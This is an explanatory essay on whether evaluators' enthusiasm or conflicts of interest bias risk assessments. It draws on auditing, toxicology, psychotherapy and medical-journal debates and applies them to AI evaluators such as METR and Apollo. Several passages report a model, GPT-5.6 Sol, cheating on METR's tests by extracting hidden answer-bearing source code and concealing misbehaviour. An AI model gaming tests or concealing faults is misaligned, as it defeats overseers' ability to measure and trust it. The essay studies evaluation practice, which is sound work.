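# Do evaluators who are enthusiastic about a technology assess its risks differently?

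## How an evaluator's attitude could enter a risk assessment

A risk assessment estimates how much harm a technology could do and how likely that harm is. Toxicologists assess chemicals, medical researchers assess drugs and, in the past few years, specialist teams have assessed advanced AI systems. An evaluator is any person or organisation that judges how well or how safely a technology works. Few evaluators are neutral about the technology they judge. Some entered the field because they admire it, some take money from its makers, and some have built a career on warning against it. Researchers in medicine and psychology have long asked whether any of this changes what evaluators find, and people working on AI have taken up the question more recently.

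### Belief and money

Enthusiasm is a favourable attitude to a technology that an evaluator holds before the evaluation begins, with or without a financial interest. Allegiance is a more specific attitude, a researcher's belief in or attachment to the method or product being tested. The term is common in psychotherapy research, where the person running a trial has sometimes invented one of the treatments. In *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015) looked for allegiance in 240 trials by checking, among other things, whether an author had developed the therapy or had trained or supervised the therapists. They class allegiance as a non-financial conflict of interest.

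An evaluator has a financial conflict of interest when they stand to gain or lose money by the finding. According to the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, the conflict exists whether or not the outside interest sways anybody. The *Principles* also counts career advancement and recognition among the interests that can distort judgement. It says the usual focus is on money because money is easier to measure and regulate, though not necessarily more corrupting.

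Belief in a technology and a financial interest in it often go together, but an evaluator can have one without the other. A surgeon who invented a technique, gave it away for free and is sure that it saves lives has strong allegiance but no financial conflict. A consultant who takes a chemical company's fee while privately thinking that the product should never have reached the market has a financial conflict but no allegiance. A somewhat similar case in AI is FAR.AI, a non-profit that works on AI safety, which explains in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges commercial developers market rates where practical, so as not to subsidise them. A financial conflict can also push an evaluator toward alarm, as when a campaign group's donors give because they fear a technology and a finding that it is safe would reduce the group's income.

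### Who evaluates advanced AI

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines AI evaluation as the empirical assessment of AI systems to establish their safety, capabilities and risks. Developers, the companies that build the systems, do much of this testing themselves, and some publish risk reports, which are arguments about how dangerous their systems are. Third-party evaluators include METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their overseers. Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, in January 2026. Governments also have their own institutes, including Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and ten of these institutes belong to an international network that runs joint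 tests. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that outside testing mostly happens when a company opts in or pays for it.

### Seven places where judgement enters

An evaluator's attitude could affect a risk assessment even if the evaluator runs a proper test and reports the result, because evidence is never complete and someone has to decide how much is enough. That decision means weighing the harm of condemning a safe product against the harm of passing a dangerous one. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, builds on the philosopher Carl Hempel's idea of inductive risk, the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Hempel placed the decision about evidence at the end of an inquiry, but Douglas argues that scientists face it throughout, when they choose a method, classify the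 data and interpret the results.

An evaluator's attitude could first affect which risks they test. AISI chose misuse for chemical, biological and cyber attacks, effects on society, autonomous action and the strength of safeguards, largely because these seemed to hold the greatest potential for harm, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. METR (2026) focused its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on what the model could do rather than whether it was inclined to misbehave, because it thought capability was the more important limit on catastrophe for current models. Both choices are sensible, but an evaluator who thinks well of a product may consider some dangers too far-fetched to test, and the assessment would then contain no bad results about them.

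Evaluators next choose what to compare the system with. AISI compares AI systems with experts, novices or other models, and sometimes compares people who have AI help with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. A system that helps beginners far more than a search engine would, but far less than a good tutor, can look alarming or modest depending on which it is compared with. Smaller details also affect the result, such as how much time the human subjects get and whether they are rewarded for doing well.

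How hard to search is probably the choice that outsiders notice least. If a test turns up nothing, either there was nothing to find or the evaluator stopped too soon. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave AI models budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual allowance. On several hard benchmarks, scores kept rising well past the usual budget, and newer models usually scored higher at the large budgets. An evaluator who stops at the usual budget will therefore understate what such a model can do, and may do so in good faith. Toxicologists know this problem too. With 50 rats at each dose, a chemical that gives cancer to one extra rat in a hundred will look harmless, and Douglas cites a cost of roughly $3 million for one two-year study of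 200 rats. Searching harder is expensive, and an evaluator who expects to find nothing has little reason to pay for it.

Evaluators must then decide what counts as a failure. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Pathologists have read the slides of the female rats' livers at least three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 for the paper industry. The slides were the same each time, but the tumour counts differed. The seven pathologists in 1990 used a new classification system that was meant to be clearer, and still disagreed so much that they settled cases by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their reading. The readings show how much room the pathologists had for judgment. They don't show that the paper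 industry's wishes influenced anyone, because the classification system had changed in the meantime.

The usual protection against wishful reading is blinding, which keeps the evaluator from knowing which group a result belongs to. It could not fully work here because the higher doses left signs of liver poisoning that any pathologist would recognise, and most of the borderline growths were in the rats given those doses.

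METR ran into the same difficulty in June 2026 when it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted the cheating runs as failures, which is its standard practice, the estimate was about 11 hours. It rose to 71 hours, with a very wide margin of error, when METR excluded those runs, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR published all three estimates and called none of them robust.

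Douglas's argument applies most strongly to the choice of threshold. A stricter standard of statistical significance misses more real harms but raises fewer false alarms. For dioxin, a missed harm damages public health, and a false alarm costs industry money. Douglas concludes that a toxicologist who sets the standard has to care about these consequences, though caring about them never counts as evidence about what dioxin does. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, objects that significance testing is a poor model of how risk assessment works or should work, and defends an assessment free of such values. If Douglas is right, an enthusiast and a sceptic can set different thresholds without either making a mistake, because they disagree about which error is worse.

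An evaluator's attitude could affect the wording of an assessment as well as the threshold. METR had seen GPT-5.6 Sol cheat and conceal misbehaviour, and it described the detection of these faults as "a reassuring sign" about OpenAI's ability to catch worse ones. It gave decent reasons, but an evaluator with a lower opinion of the company could have put the same incidents at the top of a list of warnings.

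The last step is the decision to publish, which may not be the evaluator's. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions, but also that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that rested on non-public information. Evaluators can also withhold results themselves. Dragioti and colleagues list unpublished disappointing findings among the ways allegiance might bias a body of research.

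### One set of results, two verdicts

These choices add up, as a hypothetical case shows. A company asks two careful evaluators to judge an AI agent that pays the company's invoices. Both work from the same 300 test runs. In 9 of them, the agent took an unwanted action, such as paying a bill nobody had approved.

The first evaluator reads the nine records and sets five aside, three because the instructions were ambiguous and two because the test software crashed midway. That leaves 4 unwanted actions in 295 runs, or 1.4%. This evaluator's limit is 2%, roughly the error rate of the clerks who now do the work, so the agent passes. The second evaluator keeps all nine, reasoning that instructions are ambiguous and software crashes in real use too, and gets 3%. This evaluator's limit is 1%, because nobody can reverse a payment once it has gone out, so the agent fails.

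Each evaluator could defend every step. The agent passed only because the first evaluator combined the 1.4% rate with the 2% limit, since 3% is over the 2% limit and 1.4% is over the 1% limit. Both rates are also uncertain because there were so few unwanted actions. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the data) runs from 0.5% to 3.4% on the first count and from 1.6% to 5.6% on the second. If the first evaluator had required the top of the range to be below 2%, the agent would have failed that assessment too.

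A reader could not tell from the two reports whether enthusiasm played any part. One useful check is whether the first evaluator looked for excuses only among the nine bad runs. Suppose that ambiguous instructions and crashes had affected 120 of the 300 runs, including the five excused ones. An even-handed rule would drop all 120, leaving 4 unwanted actions in 180 runs, or 2.2%, and the agent would fail by the first evaluator's own standard. A reader who sees only the finished report can easily miss such selective exclusions. When Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had AI agents analyse data under assigned beliefs, most of the resulting reports passed expert review.

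### Why a gap does not prove bias

So an evaluator's attitude could bias a risk assessment. A large gap between how often enthusiasts and other evaluators report favourably doesn't prove that it has, because unbiased evaluators can also produce such a gap.

In another invented example, 100 of 200 products are safe and 100 are dangerous. All evaluators apply the same imperfect test identically, and report favourably on 90% of the safe products and 20% of the dangerous ones. However, the enthusiasts heard from colleagues which products gave trouble, and became enthusiastic about the others. Of the 100 products they evaluate, 80 are safe. The other evaluators assess the remaining 100, of which only 20 are safe.

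| | Safe products | Dangerous products | Favourable reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 72 favourable of 80 | 4 favourable of 20 | 76 of 100 |
| Other evaluators | 18 favourable of 20 | 16 favourable of 80 | 34 of 100 |

The enthusiasts report favourably more than twice as often overall, even though none of them judged anything differently from anyone else. Within each column, the two groups report favourably at the same rate.

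A gap of this kind has three possible explanations. One is distorted judgement, where the evaluator's attitude biases some of the seven choices. Another is selection, where the difference comes from who chose to evaluate what, as in the table. Companies can also cause selection, because one that is confident in its product has more reason to invite testers in than one with doubts. Psychotherapy researchers have argued over selection for years, because a therapist may well become attached to a treatment after seeing trials in which it worked. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* points out that a correlation between allegiance and results does not show which caused which.

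The third explanation is that enthusiasts may know the technology better. An engineer who has worked with a system for three years may like it and may also know that a frightening error message is harmless. AISI wants regular technical discussions with the developer's staff who know a model best, and they presumably tend to like it. Familiarity can also produce harsher findings, since the same engineer knows where to look for faults. Some psychotherapy researchers argue that therapists who believe in a treatment deliver it better, so its advantage in their trials is real. But if the therapists put more effort into that treatment than into the one it is compared with, the comparison is unfair, and the apparent difference in skill is a source of bias.

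Having several evaluators judge the same product helps separate these explanations. If their assessments differed only because they had chosen different products, the gap should disappear. If some evaluators knew more, the gap should shrink as the others catch up, and later events should tend to support the better informed. If the gap remains when everyone has the same information, distorted judgement becomes the leading explanation, although the enthusiasts may only have set a different threshold for passing the product. Asking evaluators for an estimated failure rate as well as a pass or fail helps distinguish these two possibilities. Real data seldom separate the explanations so clearly. *Allegiance Association or Bias?* compared 19 matched pairs of psychotherapy studies and found signs of bias in 10, while real differences between the treatments best explained a minority.

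## Three views of what enthusiasm does to an evaluation

Most people who argue about evaluators hold one of three views. Some think money and attachment bias evaluators' findings without their noticing, so only well-designed institutions can keep them independent. Others think enthusiasts and insiders are often the people who know most, and that excluding them makes assessments less accurate. A third group thinks the usual worry, that evaluators understate risks, is backwards, because people who assess risks for a living have reasons to find them. All three arguments are older than advanced AI and come from disputes about accounting, medicine and nutrition.

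### Bias that evaluators do not notice

US law requires publicly traded companies to have an outside accountant, whom they pay, check their financial reports. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after it revised its past profits down by $650 million. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounting. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) try to explain how this can happen in a profession where few people are crooks. Their explanation, which they call moral seduction, is that pressures to slant a conclusion build up gradually, and most professionals who give way to them don't know they are doing so.

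The pressures in auditing had three sources. Managers choose the auditor and are more likely to replace it after a critical report. Auditors at all levels later take jobs with the companies they audit. Audit firms also sold other services, such as consulting, which by 1999 brought in 66% of the major firms' revenue and 70% of their profits.

Moore and colleagues think that an auditor who would like the accounts to be in order usually gives more weight to evidence that they are, and looks harder for flaws in evidence that they aren't. They think deliberate lying is less common. The job makes this bias worse because an auditor approves or rejects the client's figures, and people are more willing to approve a slanted proposal from someone else than to make one themselves.

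Small concessions then lead to larger ones. Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor who, in the first year, accepts an accounting practice at the limit of what the rules allow. The next year the client goes slightly past that limit, and the auditor does not object, because that would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes that the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth year the auditor and the client are both covering up. The auditor becomes dishonest through small steps, each of which seems easier to defend than admitting the last mistake.

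If this account is right, an evaluator's sincerity is weak evidence that the evaluation is unbiased. In 2000 a representative of the accountants' professional body assured US regulators that "we would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being", and he may well have believed it. The regulators were looking for an email or memo that would prove knowing corruption, and the industry's lobbyists replied that nobody had shown that consulting work had tainted a single audit. Moore and colleagues think both sides were looking for the wrong thing, since people who are unaware of their bias would not leave a written record of it.

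Moore and colleagues therefore want to change the auditor's situation. Audit firms would only do audits. A company would hire a firm for a fixed term of perhaps five years, could not fire it during that term, and would then have to switch firms. A committee of the company's board, rather than its managers, would choose the firm. Auditors would make their own assessments instead of ratifying the client's, and nobody who worked on the audit could take a job with the client. Moore and colleagues also describe a market alternative, in which companies must insure themselves against false accounts and the insurer hires the auditor.

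Critics of AI evaluation make a similar argument. In September 2026 the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Evaluators who work inside a developer on these terms are called embedded evaluators. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, without qualification.

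Gyges begins with METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Gyges also complains that METR has about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, which a bank cannot do with its regulator.

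The last two complaints, that METR is small and has no legal power, would hold even if METR were completely impartial. But they make bias more dangerous, because an evaluator who can lose access at any time is like an auditor whom the client can fire. Gyges doesn't accuse METR of bad faith in its research, and praises its candour and professionalism.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, looks at evaluators as a group. He criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations that says frontier developers should rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He maps the members' links to industry and finds that people who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support the evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with BP and Shell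 as the companies, "Carboniferous Giving" as the charity and "Cleaner Futures" as the evaluators. Few people would consider those evaluators independent just because the money had passed through a charity.

Bak-Coleman says his point is not about any individual's intentions. His test, borrowed from METR's own policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would have materially less trust in the assessment. An evaluator could fail this test even if all its findings were correct, because the test is about whether the public has good reason to trust the evaluator. Some of the disagreement about AI evaluators comes from confusing trustworthiness with correctness, as when an evaluator responds to an objection about trust by saying that its findings were correct.

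Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, think evaluators do harm even if they are unbiased. If an outside tester has to show that a system is dangerous before anyone acts, the developer can carry on until then. The campaigners think the developer should first have to show that its work is safe. This is a dispute about who should bear the consequences of a mistake, as in Douglas's argument about thresholds, and better testing wouldn't settle it. Defenders of evaluation reply that a law requiring safety tests is easier to pass once somebody knows how to run them.

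The evidence for moral seduction in auditing was weaker than the Enron story suggests. Moore and colleagues concede that there was only indirect evidence that clients' power to hire and fire auditors made audits worse, and that researchers disagreed about whether consulting fees biased audits. The theory may also be impossible to disprove, since it is hard to see what would count against it if neither an evaluator's denial nor the absence of a memo does.

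If bias of this kind exists, people with a tie to one side should judge the same facts differently from people without one, even when they gain by being accurate. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested this experimentally in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. They found that affiliation with an interested party affected private judgements as well as public statements, despite clear incentives for objectivity. This gives the theory support beyond the Enron example, but it doesn't show how large the effect is among professionals whose colleagues check their work.

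Evaluators can also point to their record of disagreeing with companies. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, as the company had said, but it was plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR published this under an agreement that let Anthropic redact non-public information but let METR disclose that Anthropic had done so. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to volunteer such a disagreement. Still, Moore and colleagues predict slanted judgments, which can include some criticism, and METR did agree with the company on the most important question, though that may be because the risk really was low.

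The evaluators also accept much of the criticism. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, asks that no developer own or govern an embedded evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on what it finds. It also asks that evaluators have full editorial control. These conditions are close to what Moore and colleagues wanted for auditors, but one large difference is that the developer still chooses the evaluator. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), published days after his first essay, lists further loopholes in the Forum's rules. METR had earlier tried to lower expectations. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes it as saying that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

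### Enthusiasts as the best informed

In 1984, the *New England Journal of Medicine* became the first major medical journal to require authors to disclose their financial interests. In 1990 it also barred people with a financial interest in a company, or in its competitor, from writing editorials and review articles about the company's products. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman thought the whole approach was a mistake. *Conflict of interest. The new McCarthyism in science* (Rothman, 1993) compares it to the hunt for communists in 1950s America, which ruined people because of whom they knew. The paper argues that readers can judge a study's methods and reasoning by reading it, and that telling them whom the author works for encourages them to skip that step.

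Others object to the term "conflict of interest" itself. *Confluence of Interest* (2015), which reports on an international meeting at the University of Pennsylvania, calls it pejorative because it presumes that somebody has behaved badly. The proposed replacement is "confluence of interest", and the idea is to align researchers' private interests with the benefit to patients. These can align, since a company that fears ruinous lawsuits has a selfish reason to want honest safety tests, but the same company also has a selfish reason to want quick ones.

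Lisa Rosenbaum, who wrote three articles on the subject as a correspondent for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, makes the case most fully. In *Reconnecting the Dots*, Rosenbaum (2015) accepts that some ties between doctors and drug companies damage science, but argues that others have done patients a great deal of good. She thinks outrage has kept people from weighing the harm against the good. If a panel on heart drugs excludes everyone who has worked with a manufacturer, it may lose the people who understand the drugs best and replace them with "people whose key asset is being conflict-free".

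Money is also only one of many things that can bias a doctor. Rosenbaum (2015), in *Understanding Bias*, lists fatigue, hunger, institutional norms and the memory of a patient who died. Researchers can't randomly assign doctors to care about tenure, ideology or future stock returns, so they can't say how much each motive matters. A rule aimed at money alone might therefore remove a small bias, leave larger ones untouched, and give readers the impression that the remaining experts are neutral. Rosenbaum writes about the moral psychology behind existing policies and, as The New Republic points out, doesn't recommend any particular policy.

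Her critics included three former senior editors of the same journal. In *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals*, Steinbrook, Kassirer and Angell (2015) answer that she has misunderstood what the rules are for. The rules exist because an editor or reader usually can't tell which doctors money has corrupted, not because most doctors are assumed to be corrupt. Judges likewise step aside from cases in which they have a financial stake, and nobody considers that an insult to them.

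They also dispute how much expertise is lost under a strict rule. Two of them had edited the journal under that rule and found it sometimes hard but nearly always possible to find outstanding authors without a conflict. If that is right, Rosenbaum's trade-off mostly disappears, at least in medicine. Advanced AI has far fewer experts, so a rule that excluded everyone who had worked for a developer, taken its money or shared an office with its staff could leave very few people who knew how to test a frontier model.

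The 1990 rule also helps answer Rothman. It let authors with financial interests publish research papers if they disclosed those interests, because readers could examine the data. It barred them from writing editorials and reviews, where readers have to rely on the author's judgement about what to cite and how to interpret it. Judging the work rather than its author is good advice when readers can see the work. Many assessments of advanced AI rest on confidential information that only the developer and the evaluator have seen, so they are closer to the editorials than to the research papers, and Rothman's argument is weaker for them.

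#### When a biased expert beats a neutral novice

An invented example shows when each side is right. Suppose an AI agent fails on 10 of every 1,000 tasks, and people are trying to estimate this rate. Insiders know the system well, so their estimates are close together, with a standard deviation of 1. But they like the system, and their estimates are 2 too low on average. Outsiders don't have this bias, but they know much less about the system, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 5.

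The typical error (the root mean square) combines bias and scatter. It is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2, for one insider and 5 for one outsider, so the insider is the better choice for anyone who can ask only one person, despite the insider's bias.

The answer changes for a panel, because averaging partly cancels independent mistakes but not a shared tilt. The average of ten insiders' estimates has a typical error of √(2² + 1²/10), about 2.0, compared with √(5²/10), about 1.6, for ten outsiders. With these numbers, outsiders do better on any panel of seven or more. They lose that advantage if their mistakes aren't independent, for example because they all relied on the same misleading manual. A reader who knew that insiders guess 2 too low could add 2 to their estimate and get a more accurate figure than either panel's, but Steinbrook and colleagues argue that the reader doesn't know this.

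#### Who is most certain

The claim that enthusiasts know most also fails to distinguish people who build a technology from people who believe in it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie separated them in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of the guidance systems that steer nuclear missiles. The engineers who produced the knowledge about a missile's accuracy had doubts because they knew how the tests had been done and where they might mislead. People who were alienated from the programme, or committed to a rival weapon, had doubts too. The most certain people were committed to the missile but had not produced the knowledge about it, and took it more or less on trust.

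MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough because uncertainty, plotted against distance from the source of the knowledge, is high at both ends and dips in the middle. If the pattern holds for AI, an engineer who has spent a year debugging a model's training would judge its risks better than an investor, a sales manager or a delighted customer, though all four might call themselves enthusiasts. Excluding the engineer from an evaluation because of a favourable attitude would lose knowledge, whereas including the customer would mostly add confidence.

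In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), however, Myanna Lahsen drew on interviews and observation among climate modellers and concluded that these producers were sometimes less able than the users of their models to see the models' shortcomings. Some users worked with measurements of the real atmosphere and noticed when a model departed from them, while the modellers had put years of their careers into the models. Working closely with a technology can therefore increase both a person's knowledge of it and their attachment to it, and the certainty trough describes cases in which the knowledge has more influence on their judgement.

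#### The case for access from inside

Among AI evaluators, Apollo Research makes the most developed argument for working closely with developers. It says that developers have far more context and expertise about their own training runs than an outsider could feasibly build up. But it doesn't conclude that developers should assess themselves, because detecting whether a model secretly works against its overseers takes different skills from building the model, and a specialist can apply those skills at several companies.

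Outside evaluators have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A model can do serious harm while the company is using it internally, long before release. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, including whether monitoring covers every use and what staff do when they see something worrying. And a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Axios that external deployment was "no longer the important barrier for harm".

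The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, also credits internal teams with deep knowledge of their systems, and outside assessors with independence, special expertise and a fresh perspective. It adds that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but not replace them.

Apollo Research has begun to try this. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to spend four months working within OpenAI, where they will look at training, testing and internal use. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain publicly the conditions and limits of the work, so readers should at least learn what the six could not see.

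Moore and colleagues would see a danger here. They cite several studies in which auditors became less independent and made worse decisions the longer their relationship with a client lasted, and experiments in which even superficial ties to one side led people to read ambiguous information in that side's favour. Four months at neighbouring desks is more than a superficial tie. But an evaluator who stays outside and sees only the final version of a model can miss a problem that any employee could have pointed out. Apollo's argument shows that access is valuable, but not that evaluators can get it without becoming attached. Apollo Research also concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation may not achieve much if evaluators lack access and resources, or if developers give their findings little weight.

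### A lean toward alarm

Both arguments so far assume that the bias to worry about favours the technology. In *White Hat Bias* (2010), Mark Cope and David Allison describe one that goes the other way. They define white hat bias as the distortion of research information in the service of ends that people may see as righteous. They wrote about obesity research, where those ends were getting people to drink fewer sugary drinks and to breastfeed their babies.

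Cope and Allison checked how later scientific papers described two trials of programmes to reduce children's and teenagers' consumption of sugary drinks. Neither trial had found a statistically significant overall effect on body mass index, although each had a more encouraging secondary result. About 84% of the papers that cited one trial, and 67% of those that cited the other, made the results sound better than they were, while almost none made them sound worse.

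They also looked at studies of whether sugary drinks are linked to weight gain. Among studies without industry funding, small ones tended to report larger effects than big ones, which suggests that small studies that found little or no effect had gone unpublished. The industry-funded studies didn't show this pattern, so a reader who discarded them would have kept only the studies that did.

Cope and Allison had themselves received money from food and drink companies, which had an obvious interest in the conclusion. Anyone can repeat their counts, though, so Rothman's advice works well here. A more serious problem is that they inferred the motive. A scientist may exaggerate a trial because the cause is good, because positive findings are easier to publish, or because they copied the description from another paper. The counts show a one-sided distortion in the literature on one public health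 issue, but they don't show that good intentions caused it.

Something similar could happen among people who assess AI. Many chose the work because they already feared the technology, and their donors tend to share the fear. A report that a model tried to deceive its testers gets attention that a report of good behavior usually doesn't. An evaluator who misses a disaster may be blamed for years, while one who warns of a disaster that never comes can say that the warning helped. This is moral seduction with the incentives reversed, since evaluators could be sincere and still lean toward finding danger.

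Several critics made this charge publicly in 2026. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, describes a self-reinforcing system in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety organisations produce and interpret alarming incidents, and charities pay for journalists to cover them. The group argues that the resulting fear strengthens demands to give evaluators more power. It believes the people who define the danger are seeking official authority to assess it, and fears they will use that authority to control what AI systems may say.

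flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down* criticizes how METR presented its findings on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that cheated on its tests. The critic argues that the underlying failure is about sixty years old. An evaluator that presents it as new, urgent and invisible from outside also makes a case for giving itself deeper access and a permanent role. Whether or not the example is fair, the incentive is real, because Apollo and METR both say that good evaluation needs more access, and both would receive it.

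Bak-Coleman also belongs partly in this camp. He dismisses as "crank claims" the idea that AI is poised to destroy humanity. He also notes that many evaluators came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into preventing an AI catastrophe. He thinks the evaluators are too close both to the companies and to a movement that fears what the companies are building.

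The weakness of these critiques is that they are mostly about the evaluators rather than their results. For example, Foundation for Freedom Online objects that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders, which has no bearing on whether a model cheated on a test. To show that evaluators lean toward alarm, a critic would have to find assessments that overstated a danger and show that evaluators overstate dangers more often than they understate them. An old problem can also be serious, and its age doesn't show how often it occurs in GPT-5.6 Sol.

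Shared beliefs also have an innocent explanation. The people who study AI risk most closely may be worried because of what they have learned. This is the argument from expertise again, applied to pessimists, and anyone who accepts it for a drug company's consultants should be willing to consider it for METR. Its flaw in both cases is that people may have held their opinion before looking at any evidence and chosen the job because of it.

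Campaigners who want to ban superintelligence make the opposite complaint. They say that evaluators hardly ever mention human extinction in public, and that this silence reassures people who ought to be frightened. Evaluators can't be both too alarming and too reassuring about the same thing, but criticism from both sides doesn't show that they have got it right. The critics may just have started from different opinions about how dangerous AI is.

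### Four questions on which the views part

Much of this dispute is about values, such as how much a society should give up to have evaluators who appear independent. But the three camps also predict different behavior from evaluators, and they disagree on four questions of fact.

People who worry about unnoticed bias and people who worry about alarmism both say that attitude alone shifts judgement, though they have different attitudes in mind. Those who defend insiders think that a favourable attitude is often just a sign of knowledge. Researchers can test whether attitude alone matters by randomly assigning people an attitude or a tie and then showing everyone the same evidence. Random assignment rules out selection and superior knowledge, so any difference must come from the attitude or tie. The size of the difference matters as much as its existence, because a shift too small to move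 a product across a safety threshold would hardly justify excluding the best-informed evaluators.

If money biases evaluators more than belief does, METR's refusal to take money from developers is an important safeguard, and a charity full of people who believe in the technology may be a fairly good evaluator. If belief biases them more, rules about money don't address the larger problem, and an evaluator's career history and friendships deserve more attention than its finances. Rosenbaum doubts that anyone can separate the two motives. But sometimes one is present without the other, and studies of such cases can partly answer which matters more.

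Evaluators whose findings turn out wrong should lose credibility and, eventually, work. If that threat is strong enough, enthusiasts and people with conflicts of interest can be allowed to keep evaluating. Moore and colleagues doubt that it is, because the loss of reputation is distant and uncertain while the client's displeasure is immediate. An individual auditor may also care less about the firm's reputation than about keeping one important client happy. Reputation also works only if mistakes come to light. Investors can compare a profit forecast with the actual profit within months, but a mistaken judgement that catastrophic risk is low might go unrefuted for years. A false alarm can be equally hard to expose. If a developer adds safeguards after a warning and nothing bad happens, the warning may have been mistaken or the safeguards may have prevented harm.

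The funding of AI evaluators doesn't show whether they tend to understate or overstate risk. Donors with stakes in AI companies would profit from reassuring reports, but many of the same donors give money because they fear a catastrophe. METR's review of Anthropic is consistent with either tendency, since METR agreed that the risk was low but also thought that the company might have missed a warning sign. It would help to compare many assessments with later events, or with assessments of the same systems by people who have different funders and different fears. Such a comparison might not find a single tendency, because an evaluator could be too lenient with the developer that gives it access and too pessimistic about AI in general.

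## Does attitude alone change a judgement of risk?

Nobody seems to have taken a group of competent evaluators and made a random half of them enthusiastic about a technology. Some psychologists have come fairly close by shifting the opinions of students and members of the public, which is easy to do, and others by assigning forensic experts to one side of a fictitious court case. There are also surveys of scientists with different employers, and medical trials in which some assessors knew which treatment a patient had received and others didn't.

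### Liking a technology and thinking it safe

People tend to rate the technologies they consider riskier as less beneficial. They tend to see vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as very beneficial and fairly safe, and cigarettes, alcohol and food additives as risky and not very useful. Among technologies in actual use, the riskier ones should if anything be more beneficial, because technologies that are both dangerous and useless seldom survive. Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found that the inverse relationship in people's ratings depended on their general feeling about the technology. People who liked a technology judged its benefits high and its risks low, and people who disliked it did the opposite.

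Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people's judgements of a technology's risk follow from their feelings about it. On their account, a person judging the risk of nuclear power relies on an overall good or bad impression of it rather than going through reactor designs and accident statistics. They called this shortcut the affect heuristic, affect being the psychologists' word for a feeling that something is good or bad. The earlier findings could not establish this account, because a person who answered the question about risk with a net figure, the risks minus the benefits, would produce the same pattern without consulting any feeling.

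In Finucane and colleagues' first experiment, 54 Australian psychology students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants. Half had about five seconds for each rating, on the theory that hurried people rely more on feeling, and the rest had no time limit. Across students, the correlation between an item's risk and its benefit averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none). For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 under pressure and 0.07 without. However, the sample was small, and the groups differed much less when the researchers calculated a correlation for each student instead (−0.45 under pressure and −0.33 without). The weak correlation among the unhurried students may be the most relevant result here, since professional evaluators usually have weeks to reach a judgement.

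The second experiment used short texts to change how people felt about a technology. At the University of Oregon, 213 students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a text about each, and rated them again. Depending on the student's group, all three texts said that the risk was high, the risk was low, the benefit was high, or the benefit was low. The high-benefit text on nuclear power explained that it needs no imported oil and could meet growing demand for electricity. The text didn't mention accidents, radiation or waste, so readers who judged risk only by evidence about risk had no reason to change their rating of nuclear power's risk.

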